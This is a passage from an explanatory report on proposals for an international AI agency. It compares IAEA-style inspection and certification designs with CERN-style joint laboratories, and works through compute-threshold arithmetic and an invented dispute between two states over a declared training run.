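# What an international AI agency could rule on: proposed technical powers, staffing, funding and independence

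## What an international AI agency could be asked to decide

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation of states that would oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence across borders. No such agency with inspection powers exists. Researchers, companies and campaign groups have published designs since 2023. Many are modelled on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, or CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states run and fund together. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA in May 2023. In autumn 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented both models to staff as possible futures, according to Inc. Russia, citing a report in The Information.

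The designs differ on what the agency could decide. Under some, it could rule that a state's account of its own computing is false. Others would have it audit AI models or judge whether a national regulator meets the required standard, and a few would limit it to gathering and publishing information. A *technical ruling* is a decision on a disputed technical fact or on whether someone has met a technical standard. Any body that issues such rulings will eventually issue one that a powerful member dislikes, so its staffing, funding and independence from members matter as much as its formal powers.

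### Training compute and how to count it

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, as it processes data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. Regulatory proposals set limits on both, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives typical figures of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the capacity of a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. Because chips differ in speed, drafters often count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American firm NVIDIA.

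Training compute can be estimated from the model or from the hardware. For a language model, the usual rule is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The rule uses six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. The hardware estimate requires no knowledge of the model and multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak they reached.

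The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers in the European Union to use either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The technical report *Thomson* (2026), on a family of language models, includes a developer's own calculations using the hardware method. One small stage used 8 chips for 900 seconds at a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, which comes to 4.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The weak point in such calculations is utilisation, which a developer can measure but a rival state has to guess. For their larger model, the developers used utilisation rates measured stage by stage on the smaller one, and the total was about 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given.

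A *compute threshold* is a level of training compute above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it or refrain from it. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵ (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Providers that cross the EU threshold have two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The thresholds are so far apart because they serve different purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT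 for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a few companies, while Scher and colleagues want to stop frontier AI from advancing at all.

Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas large-scale training needs big clusters of chips that outsiders can locate and measure, and that one company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Compute is a much weaker measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated, and that a FLOP count leaves out how people distribute and use the finished model. It recommends using thresholds, if at all, as an easily applied first filter. OpenAI suggested a different measure in November 2026. According to Anews'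 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An agency would have to test the model itself to rule on perplexity, whereas it could in principle rule on compute by inspecting only the data centre.

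Most regimes would begin with a *compute declaration*, a state's or company's statement of the chips it holds or the training runs it has carried out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations that states make when they join an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and firms that rent out computing power check the notice before granting access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares current rules in three jurisdictions and finds that all three rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

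### A test dispute

An invented case shows what an agency would face once somebody challenges a declaration. Two states, A and B, belong to an agreement that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the draft by Scher and colleagues. State A declares a single run: a model of 20 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens. By the rule of six,

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

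which is under the threshold. State B replies that A's cluster of 2,048 H100-equivalents ran for 40 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster could have performed

2,048 × (40 × 86,400) × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

nearly three times the limit.

Both figures can be correct, because A counted the compute that one run needed and B counted the compute that the chips could have performed. At the speed B assumes, the declared run takes about 10 days, so the dispute is about what the chips did in the other 30 days, when they could have performed another 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

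The 30% measurement error that the EU tolerates is too small to explain the difference between A's and B's figures. A's figure plus 30% is still below the threshold, and B's minus 30% is still about twice the threshold. A wrong guess about utilisation could explain it. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak instead of 40%, the declared run would fill the whole 40 days, and A would have nothing left to explain. At about 14%, the cluster would just reach the 10²⁴ threshold.

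Even if B is right about the 40%, the 30 days have several possible explanations, each with different legal consequences. A may have used the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference, so A would not have broken rules of that type. A may have been generating synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another. The EU counts that towards training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, but a treaty might not. A may have trained the declared model on some 24 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion, which would be a clear violation. Or it may have trained three more models of the declared size, each under the limit, in which case its offence would be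 failing to declare those runs.

Technical methods could narrow these possibilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. But B may not want to show an agency how it knows about the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and may miss smaller ones, so B probably learned of this cluster from spies, informants or sales records.

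### Four levels of power

The weakest power an agency could have over this dispute is *collecting information*. It would receive A's declaration and B's complaint, perhaps ask A for more detail, and circulate the papers to members. It might also publish the two sums side by side, but it would not say which was correct.

A *finding of fact* states what happened without ruling on whether it was lawful. For example, the agency might find that a cluster performed 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that three quarters of it was used for inference. The agency may also have to state that it cannot tell what happened, and the IAEA's practice shows that such a statement can have legal weight.

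In a *finding of breach*, the agency decides that A has broken its obligations. To do this it must interpret the agreement as well as establish the facts. It may have to decide whether synthetic data counts, whether three medium-sized runs on one cluster are really one large run, or whether an honest mistake about utilisation excuses a false declaration. How much interpretation is needed depends on how the rule is written. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the agency finds a single training run of 2.8 × 10²⁴, there is little left to dispute, and whoever makes the finding of fact has in effect made the finding of breach too. A vaguer duty, such as a duty to cooperate, leaves much more room for politics.

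*Ordering a remedy* is the strongest power. The agency might tell A to delete the model, shut down the cluster or admit permanent inspectors, and might cut off A's supply of chips if it refuses. The proposals give the agency different combinations of these powers. An agency that can only make findings of fact may still have a good deal of influence if members have agreed in advance what they will do when a finding goes against one of them.

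### Who decides in the IAEA

International agencies usually have three main bodies. A conference of all members meets about once a year. A smaller *governing council* of member-state representatives takes the political decisions, and a *technical secretariat*, the permanent expert staff under a director-general, does the daily work. In the IAEA, each member has one vote in the General Conference, which approves the budget and elects most of the governing council, the 35-nation Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the rest from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, and no state has a veto.

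Article XII of the IAEA Statute sets out how these organs handle a suspected violation. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred", and reports it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may suspend the state's membership rights on the Board's recommendation. These sanctions affect only a state that receives help from the agency or values its membership. Serious coercion is left to the Security Council, where the five permanent members do have vetoes.

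On paper, then, the inspectors determine whether a state is complying, and everything after that follows automatically. Practice has moved away from this. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, notes that members have never tried to agree on a definition of non-compliance. In 2003 the United States pressed the secretariat to use the word about Iran because it expected the word to trigger a report to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were negotiating with Tehran, wanted to avoid it. The director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, took legal advice and wrote of "breaches" instead. As of Findlay's article, the secretariat had not used "non-compliance" in any later case. Findlay describes the secretariat's task as giving strictly factual reports that still leave no doubt that a violation has occurred, and he assigns the formal declaration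 to the Board and the Security Council. The present director-general, Rafael Grossi, similarly told reporters in June 2026 that the agency verifies facts and does not assess political intentions (Tastan Sevinc, 2026).

The latest Iranian case shows how far the stages can diverge. On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in which it found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material constituted non-compliance. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, citing a clause of Iran's own inspection agreement. This second finding counts against the inspected state even though it records only what the agency could not establish. A similar clause in an AI agreement would greatly change the test dispute, because B could rely on A's failure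 to account for its chips over the 30 days without having to show what they did.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* reads Article XII as a series of steps, the last three of which can be taken together or one at a time. In June 2025 the Board separated them and postponed its report to the Security Council. It then held four more meetings without reporting Iran, which France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained about in a joint statement (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Board finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, gives the vote as 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and expects no concrete action from the Security Council because Russia and China, which both voted against, have vetoes there. In a joint statement with Iran, the two governments said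 the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The agency followed the same route in 2026, but Russia and China had changed their position, and better evidence from the inspectors could not have made up for that.

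### Five questions for every proposal

Five questions bring out the differences between the proposed agencies, and the test dispute gives each of them a concrete form.

1. What may the agency rule on? It might be able to say what A's chips did during the 30 days, or only whether A's national regulator meets an international standard, or nothing beyond the fact that A and B disagree.

2. Who makes the final finding? It could be the secretariat, the governing council, a panel of scientists or a court. If it is the council and A has a seat there, the rules must settle whether A votes on its own case.

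3. Who staffs the agency? Engineers who can read the records of a large training cluster tend to work for AI companies, and many of those companies will be based in states like A and B. An agency has to hire such people, borrow them from governments or do without.

4. Who pays? The IAEA's members pay most of its regular costs through *assessed contributions*, compulsory payments on a fixed scale. Money and findings meet in the voting rules: a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote, and one governor could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

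5. What protects the findings from members? Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from outside the agency, and members undertake not to influence them. The same article puts the director-general under the control of the Board, which consists of member states. This shields an inspector from A or B acting alone. It gives much less protection against a majority of the Board, and none against a Board that accepts the finding and then puts off acting on it.

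## Design papers: an agency that audits models or certifies states

An agency that oversees AI can examine the companies that build it or the governments that regulate those companies. The main designs published since May 2023 differ on which to examine, and some include both. The choice determines what evidence the agency sees and who bears the consequences when it finds fault.

### Examining the developer

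In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argue that the world will probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee every development effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits, limit deployment and set security levels. These powers would be very strong, because the agency could impose remedies, such as limits on deployment, as well as make findings through inspections and tests. Companies would start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

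The post does not say who would make the final finding, who would staff or pay for the authority, how it would resist pressure from its members, or what would happen if a developer disputed a result.

OpenAI wants projects below the threshold to remain free of licences and audits. In the test dispute, State A's declared run is under the limit, so by A's account the agency has no authority to inspect the data centre. But the agency can verify that account only by inspecting. It therefore needs a power to check whether a developer has crossed the threshold, separate from its powers over developers who have. OpenAI does suggest tracking compute and energy use, which might provide this check. Electricity records could show that A's chips were busy during the 30 unexplained days and so support B's estimate of utilisation. They would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering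 users' requests, since both use power.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, one of them a joint project for safety research. Its authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The institution closest to OpenAI's idea, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The authors rank the ways of monitoring by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change. The next is to check that governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, that they enforce them. The most intrusive is for the organisation to detect and inspect large data centres. The authors do not choose among these methods, but they warn that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

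That choice would determine what the organisation could do about the 30 days. Under self-reporting, it would receive A's declaration and have nothing to compare it with. If it monitored governments, it could say whether A had suitable rules. Only inspection would let it rule on the chips. Ho and colleagues expect states to resist inspection because they fear losing secrets, and to hesitate over any high-stakes agreement because they fear others will cheat undetected. They suggest that automated monitoring might examine large training runs without exposing the secrets.

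They also doubt that standards can keep up. International standard-setting is slow, and the paper cites estimates that the cost of the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A small group of leading states could move faster but might then find it harder to recruit other countries. They don't say who would make the final finding, only that it is unclear which procedures would be both legitimate and effective.

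In July 2026, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, proposed a much more modest version in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026). He argues that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He proposes that the UN set up a small permanent evaluation unit through its current reform programme, UN80, using existing resources such as its International Computing Center. The UN would invite the laboratories to extend their existing agreements to the unit.

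Companies have some reason to accept, since a UN evaluation would give them a credential valid in more countries. But the unit could not compel anyone, and Accascina does not say who would approve its results or what would follow from a bad one. The unit could do very little in the test dispute. A could refuse, and if A did hand over its model, testing alone would show the evaluators what the model can do but not how much compute went into it.

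### Examining the state

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would normally leave the regulation of companies to their own governments. Its main power would be *jurisdictional certification*, a ruling that a state's own regulation of AI meets an international standard. The paper takes the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how each state supervises aviation and publishes a report. ICAO does not impose penalties itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines if it decides that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards.

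An audit of a model starts with a single developer. The examiners need access to the model, which Trager and colleagues describe as ranging from sending it inputs and reading its outputs to studying its internal parameters and training environment. They compare the results with a safety standard. If the model fails, the developer bears the consequences, which may include having to add safeguards or postpone the release.

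To certify states, the IAIO would first write standards for regulators, together with the regulators. Each state would put the standards into its own law, and the IAIO would assess whether the law is adequate and whether the state can reliably enforce it. Most of the evidence would come from the state, which must make information about its regulation available. The IAIO would probably also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it assesses how effectively countries fight money laundering. If a state fails, other states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include its AI, and they might stop selling it advanced chips. This penalty would affect all of the state's AI companies, including those that obeyed the rules. If the IAIO had no other penalty, it might hesitate to use this one against a large economy over one doubtful data centre. It could copy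 the FATF's milder option, a "grey" list for countries with weak controls, which the FATF keeps in addition to its "black" list.

Trade penalties usually suffer from a free-rider problem, because each state would like others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest that states should have to write the trade restrictions into domestic law to be certified. Penalties would then apply by default, and states would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues admit that if one important market left, it could set off a chain of departures. They also think the IAIO would not need a treaty to give it authority, because states would follow its standards to keep their access to trade.

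To enforce the import ban, a customs authority must know where a company trained the AI that went into a product, but software crosses borders without passing through a port. The authors accept that controls on software would have to develop further. They mention existing techniques for marking the origin of digital files, but they do not say who would decide a dispute about where a model came from.

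As evidence that certification works, the authors note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The figures show that such systems can operate for decades and that states change their laws in response. They are weaker evidence about safety, because aircraft improved enormously for other reasons and the authors credit much of the gain to national regulators, airlines and airports. They also concede that money laundering trends are hard to measure, so a country can comply with the recommendations without anyone knowing whether money laundering there has fallen.

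The standards that Trager and colleagues sketch fit the test dispute well. States would license AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute (the paper's example is 10²⁴ FLOP), companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for the chips they buy and report customers who train frontier models. A's cluster has 2,048 chips, so A's regulator should already have records covering the 30 days. The IAIO could ask for those records and rule that a regulator that cannot produce them does not meet the standard.

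This ruling would not require a visit to the data centre, but it would not establish what the chips were used for. If the regulator answers that a company used them for inference, the IAIO must either accept the answer or declare the regulator unreliable. A could also have avoided the licence by spreading its chips over three sites of about 683 each. The authors foresee this and suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

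A could end the inquiry by calling the cluster military. The IAIO covers only civilian AI, which excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Its assessors could hardly check the claim from published law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence rules because governments often don't publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

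### Sovereignty and dependence on national regulators

One argument for certification is that it spares sovereignty, because states keep their own regulators and can choose their own legal methods for meeting the standard. Company secrets also stay in the country, because international staff never enter the laboratories. Trager and colleagues call the national agency a "firewall" for this reason, and mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Governments that host leading AI companies would have similar fears about an inspectorate with staff from rival states.

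Certification still intrudes on a state in other ways. The state has to adopt rules that it wrote only in part, perhaps including trade restrictions against its own partners, and it loses markets if the IAIO finds its enforcement inadequate. The paper also considers making trade access depend on direct monitoring of companies by the IAIO or a leading state, which it says would probably be controversial. Certification mainly protects the state's control over people and information inside the data centre, which may well matter most to governments worried about espionage.

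Because of this protection, the IAIO learns about companies mainly from the governments that regulate them. A review of staffing, powers and past penalties can expose a weak regulator, but it is much less likely to expose a competent one that is helping its government conceal a training run. Governments have a motive to conceal training runs if they believe they are in a race.

One of several partial remedies that Trager and colleagues propose is for the IAIO to monitor companies directly when their government asks. This would help small states that cannot afford their own regulator and make those states' claims more believable. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections to those of a lift company and said that a notice saying the owner had inspected the lift himself would be less credible. But Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to build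 their own regulators, so the countries with the most powerful models would be inspecting their own companies.

The paper also suggests that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are. A register would confirm the size of A's cluster but not show how A used it. The IAIO could also accept intelligence from governments. The IAEA began to consider such material after the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, while keeping its own ability to judge whether it was true. States could brief the director-general privately, and only a few employees saw the material. B could use a similar channel to explain how it knows about A's cluster without exposing its sources. The IAIO would then need analysts who could test B's claim, and it might rule against A on evidence that A could not see.

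Certification therefore suits a world where most governments want to meet the standard but some lack the means. The IAIO could find out which ones need help and provide it. Certification is poorly suited to the test dispute, where B doubts A's honesty and the IAIO would have to ask A's own officials for the answer.

### Inspections backed by a chip embargo

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency. It would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to the benefits of AI. Unlike the IAIO, it would monitor individual companies and computing clusters and might inspect them itself. A state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield describes the difference between his agency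 and the IAIO as a spectrum, and his proposal has elements of both because it would monitor companies but penalize states.

Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages. Monitoring would begin with checks on whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and whether independent findings matched them. Remote checks of the hardware would come next. In one method, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Inspectors would visit data centres last, and might check only a random selection of chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model inspection agreement.

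The penalty comes from a separate *Secure Chips Agreement*, which he models on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that do not comply with the agency's standards. They would first set up a register of chips, which could start with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each sale would add to a record of who is responsible for a chip, and random audits would look for missing chips. Later chips could contain hardware that verifies their location from the time they take to answer a signal.

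Belfield thinks the threat would work for two reasons. Advanced chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. And the companies that control essential steps in production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could begin with a small group. Both points make the penalty strong against a country that imports its chips but weak against the producers. If A were the United States, its allies would have to withhold manufacturing or equipment from the country on which many of them depend for defence.

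The test dispute is too small for Belfield's agency, because his threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the limit in the invented treaty. Multiplying the chip count and FLOP totals by 100 gives a case that fits, with 204,800 chips, a declared total of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an alleged total of 2.8 × 10²⁶. If the agency had been sending challenges throughout the 40 days, it could say whether the chips were busy after the declared run ended. A finding that they were busy would contradict A if A had claimed they were idle, but it would not help if A claimed to have used them for inference. The agency could not send the challenges afterwards, so it would have to be monitoring A before B complained.

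The design also leaves unclear who would decide that A had failed, which is its most important gap for an agency meant to produce technical rulings. Belfield's description of the chips agreement refers to states "determined to be compliant" without naming who determines it. The agency would help monitor compliance, while the participating states could reassess a country that improved. If the agency's experts make the decision, exporters have promised in advance to act on a technical finding. But if it is left to the exporters, the agency only gives advice, and trade or alliance interests can influence the result.

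Belfield discusses several other weaknesses. An embargo encourages smuggling, domestic chip production and training methods that need less compute. Countries excluded from the supply may complain, as critics of the NPT do, that the rules divide the world unfairly. He replies that US export controls already restrict access and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain it. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made large clusters unnecessary.

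### Staff, money and protection from members

All these designs have more to say about what an agency would examine than about who would work there or who would pay.

| Proposal | Who makes the final finding | Staff | Money | Protection from members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ho and colleagues | Not stated | Possible help from industry groups with monitoring | Not stated | Not stated |
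| Trager and colleagues | The IAIO's certification body | Limited terms, with regional quotas | Initial investment by a group of states | A balanced board |
| Belfield | Unclear: the agency or the exporting states | National AI safety institutes at first, the agency's own auditors later | Not stated | Not stated |
| Accascina | Not stated | A small technical unit within the UN | Existing UN assets, no budget | Not stated |

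Ho and colleagues want a "clear buffer" between experts and policymakers in a separate scientific commission that would assess evidence about AI. They do not extend it to the organisation that would monitor compliance, where a finding could have far worse consequences for a state.

Trager and colleagues give the fullest account of an agency's internal governance, but two parts of it are in tension. They cite research by the political scientist Ranjit Lall for the view that a permanent secretariat, independent of the members, makes an international organisation more credible and effective. Later they suggest that the governing body could elect the IAIO's staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Elections and quotas would reassure states outside the leading group that they had a voice, but would also make assessors' jobs depend on the governments whose regulators they assess. A ban on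 second terms might reduce the problem, though the agency would then regularly lose experienced staff.

Trager and colleagues think the IAIO must draw on private companies' expertise in an organised way, as ICAO does with its technical panels. They worry that companies could gain too much influence over the standards, and point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power. The IAIO's board would include technical experts and civil society alongside states with and without leading AI industries. It could reserve seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does. A and B might both have seats, and the paper has no rule on whether a state may vote on its own certificate.

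Even setting a compute threshold could make the IAIO dependent on its strongest members. Because algorithms keep improving, the IAIO must know how efficient the best ones are to choose a sensible limit, but a company that has found a tenfold improvement will want to keep it secret. The authors suggest that the IAIO could learn how efficient the algorithm is without seeing the algorithm itself, or consider a standard that a state recommends without fully explaining the technical reasons. In the second case, the IAIO would have little basis to tell a sound recommendation from one that favours the state's own companies.

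The IAIO proposal leaves the body's legal form open. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Funding is a larger omission. Under the proposal, a group of aligned states could invest in creating the IAIO, but the discussion of its governance includes no budget and no rule about late payments. Belfield's chapter does not specify who would pay for his agency either. Both bodies would need expensive specialists every year, and a state unhappy with a ruling could withhold its contribution.

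### Would states agree?

A design paper can show that a mandate is coherent, meaning that the agency has a standard to apply, a way to get evidence and a consequence to attach to its findings. Trager and colleagues come closest to this, although their evidence is weakest where a government is dishonest. OpenAI's post lacks an inspection power, and Belfield's agreement lacks a decision-maker. A design paper cannot show that governments would sign up, and on that point the papers rely on historical comparisons.

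Accascina compares the present to 1953, when Washington and Moscow dominated nuclear technology and an agreement looked impossible, yet the IAEA began work four years later. He concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories to a multilateral body. He does not mention that the nuclear powers shared an interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb, which Trager and colleagues consider an important difference from AI. Inspections under the NPT verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to examine the leading powers themselves, or their regulators, and those powers disagree about how to regulate AI.

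States can reach agreement quickly when their interests coincide. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. They propose agreeing on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit, and they would let a smaller group start first if necessary. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to set up. He considers an agency of US allies without China more likely, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency would have no authority over a compute dispute between the United States and China, though it could settle one between, say, Britain and Japan.

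Bringing the proposal to the UN would not remove the problem. At a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the organisation could give poorer countries real power over AI rules. She began her answer by saying that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*).

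## Design papers: a joint laboratory on the model of CERN

A joint laboratory would do AI work itself on behalf of its member states, rather than inspect work done by others. Its advocates, who name the idea after CERN, hope that states which build AI together will have less reason to check up on each other. They disagree on whether the laboratory would study companies' models, compete with the companies or replace them.

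### How CERN decides

CERN's highest body is its Council. Each member state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has one vote. A simple majority decides most questions, although the delegates try to get close to unanimity. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. The Council sets the research programme and the budget, and appoints the director-general, who runs the laboratory. A Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council on research priorities and senior appointments. The committee recommends its own members, and the Council chooses them for their standing in physics. Some come from countries outside CERN.

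CERN's members pay according to their average national income over the previous three years. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) credits much of CERN's success to this steady funding and to the freedom it gives researchers. In 2022 Germany paid 20.3% of the contributions, the United Kingdom 14.2% and France 13.4%, which was nearly half the total, though each had one vote.

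On its own site, CERN can establish facts and order remedies. After a serious accident, the director-general appoints a group to investigate and a board to draw conclusions. If staff are exposed to too much lead or benzene, the research group must stop work until it has protected them. CERN also commissioned panels of scientists in 2003 and 2008 to study whether its Large Hadron Collider could cause a catastrophe, for example by creating black holes. Both panels found no danger, and the Council endorsed their reports. CERN wanted to run the collider and had chosen the panels itself, but other scientists have since reached the same conclusion independently.

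CERN has no comparable authority over what members do at home. Article II of its Convention, which Frazier quotes, provides for collaboration in research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars CERN from military work and requires it to cooperate with laboratories in member states, but that duty does not include a right to inspect them. CERN has hardly needed such a right, because a member would gain little military or commercial advantage from colliding particles in secret. Several members even closed their own physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to CERN.

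### Studying other developers' models

Ho and colleagues list CERN as a precedent for their AI Safety Project. The Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced models to find technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. It could report that a safeguard fails, but it would not police developers. A separate governance organisation, which Ho and colleagues also propose, would monitor compliance.

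The Project's weakness is that it would study models it does not own. Ho and colleagues name access to models as one of its main challenges. They also doubt that it is worth taking safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Chatham House, a London think tank, also raises the access problem in its assessment of a CERN for AI. Researchers would need training data and design details that companies prefer to keep secret, and voluntary promises of access may have little effect without a legal duty to provide it. Some tests may require a copy of the model, which could then leak.

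### A single laboratory and a ban everywhere else

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) would remove this dependence by allowing only the joint laboratory to train models above a set amount of compute. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Every signatory would ban larger training runs on its territory and require cloud providers to block them. Members would also track AI chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

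Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because an audit of a finished model may come too late. If dangerous capabilities can appear during training, the overseers must be able to stop the run. The group thinks this requires a single, tightly controlled facility, but would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a less secure compromise.

MAGIC's most important ruling would be whether a model is safe enough for its staff to build a stronger one. The staff would start at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to make models of that strength provably safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the safer designs they have in mind have little empirical support so far. They also don't say who would decide whether a proof was good enough. *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC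 with a global cap on compute, assigns the judgement on safety to "world leaders and AI experts", two groups that could easily disagree.

### A European laboratory with a budget

The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and make Europe more competitive. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Companies could still train their own models.

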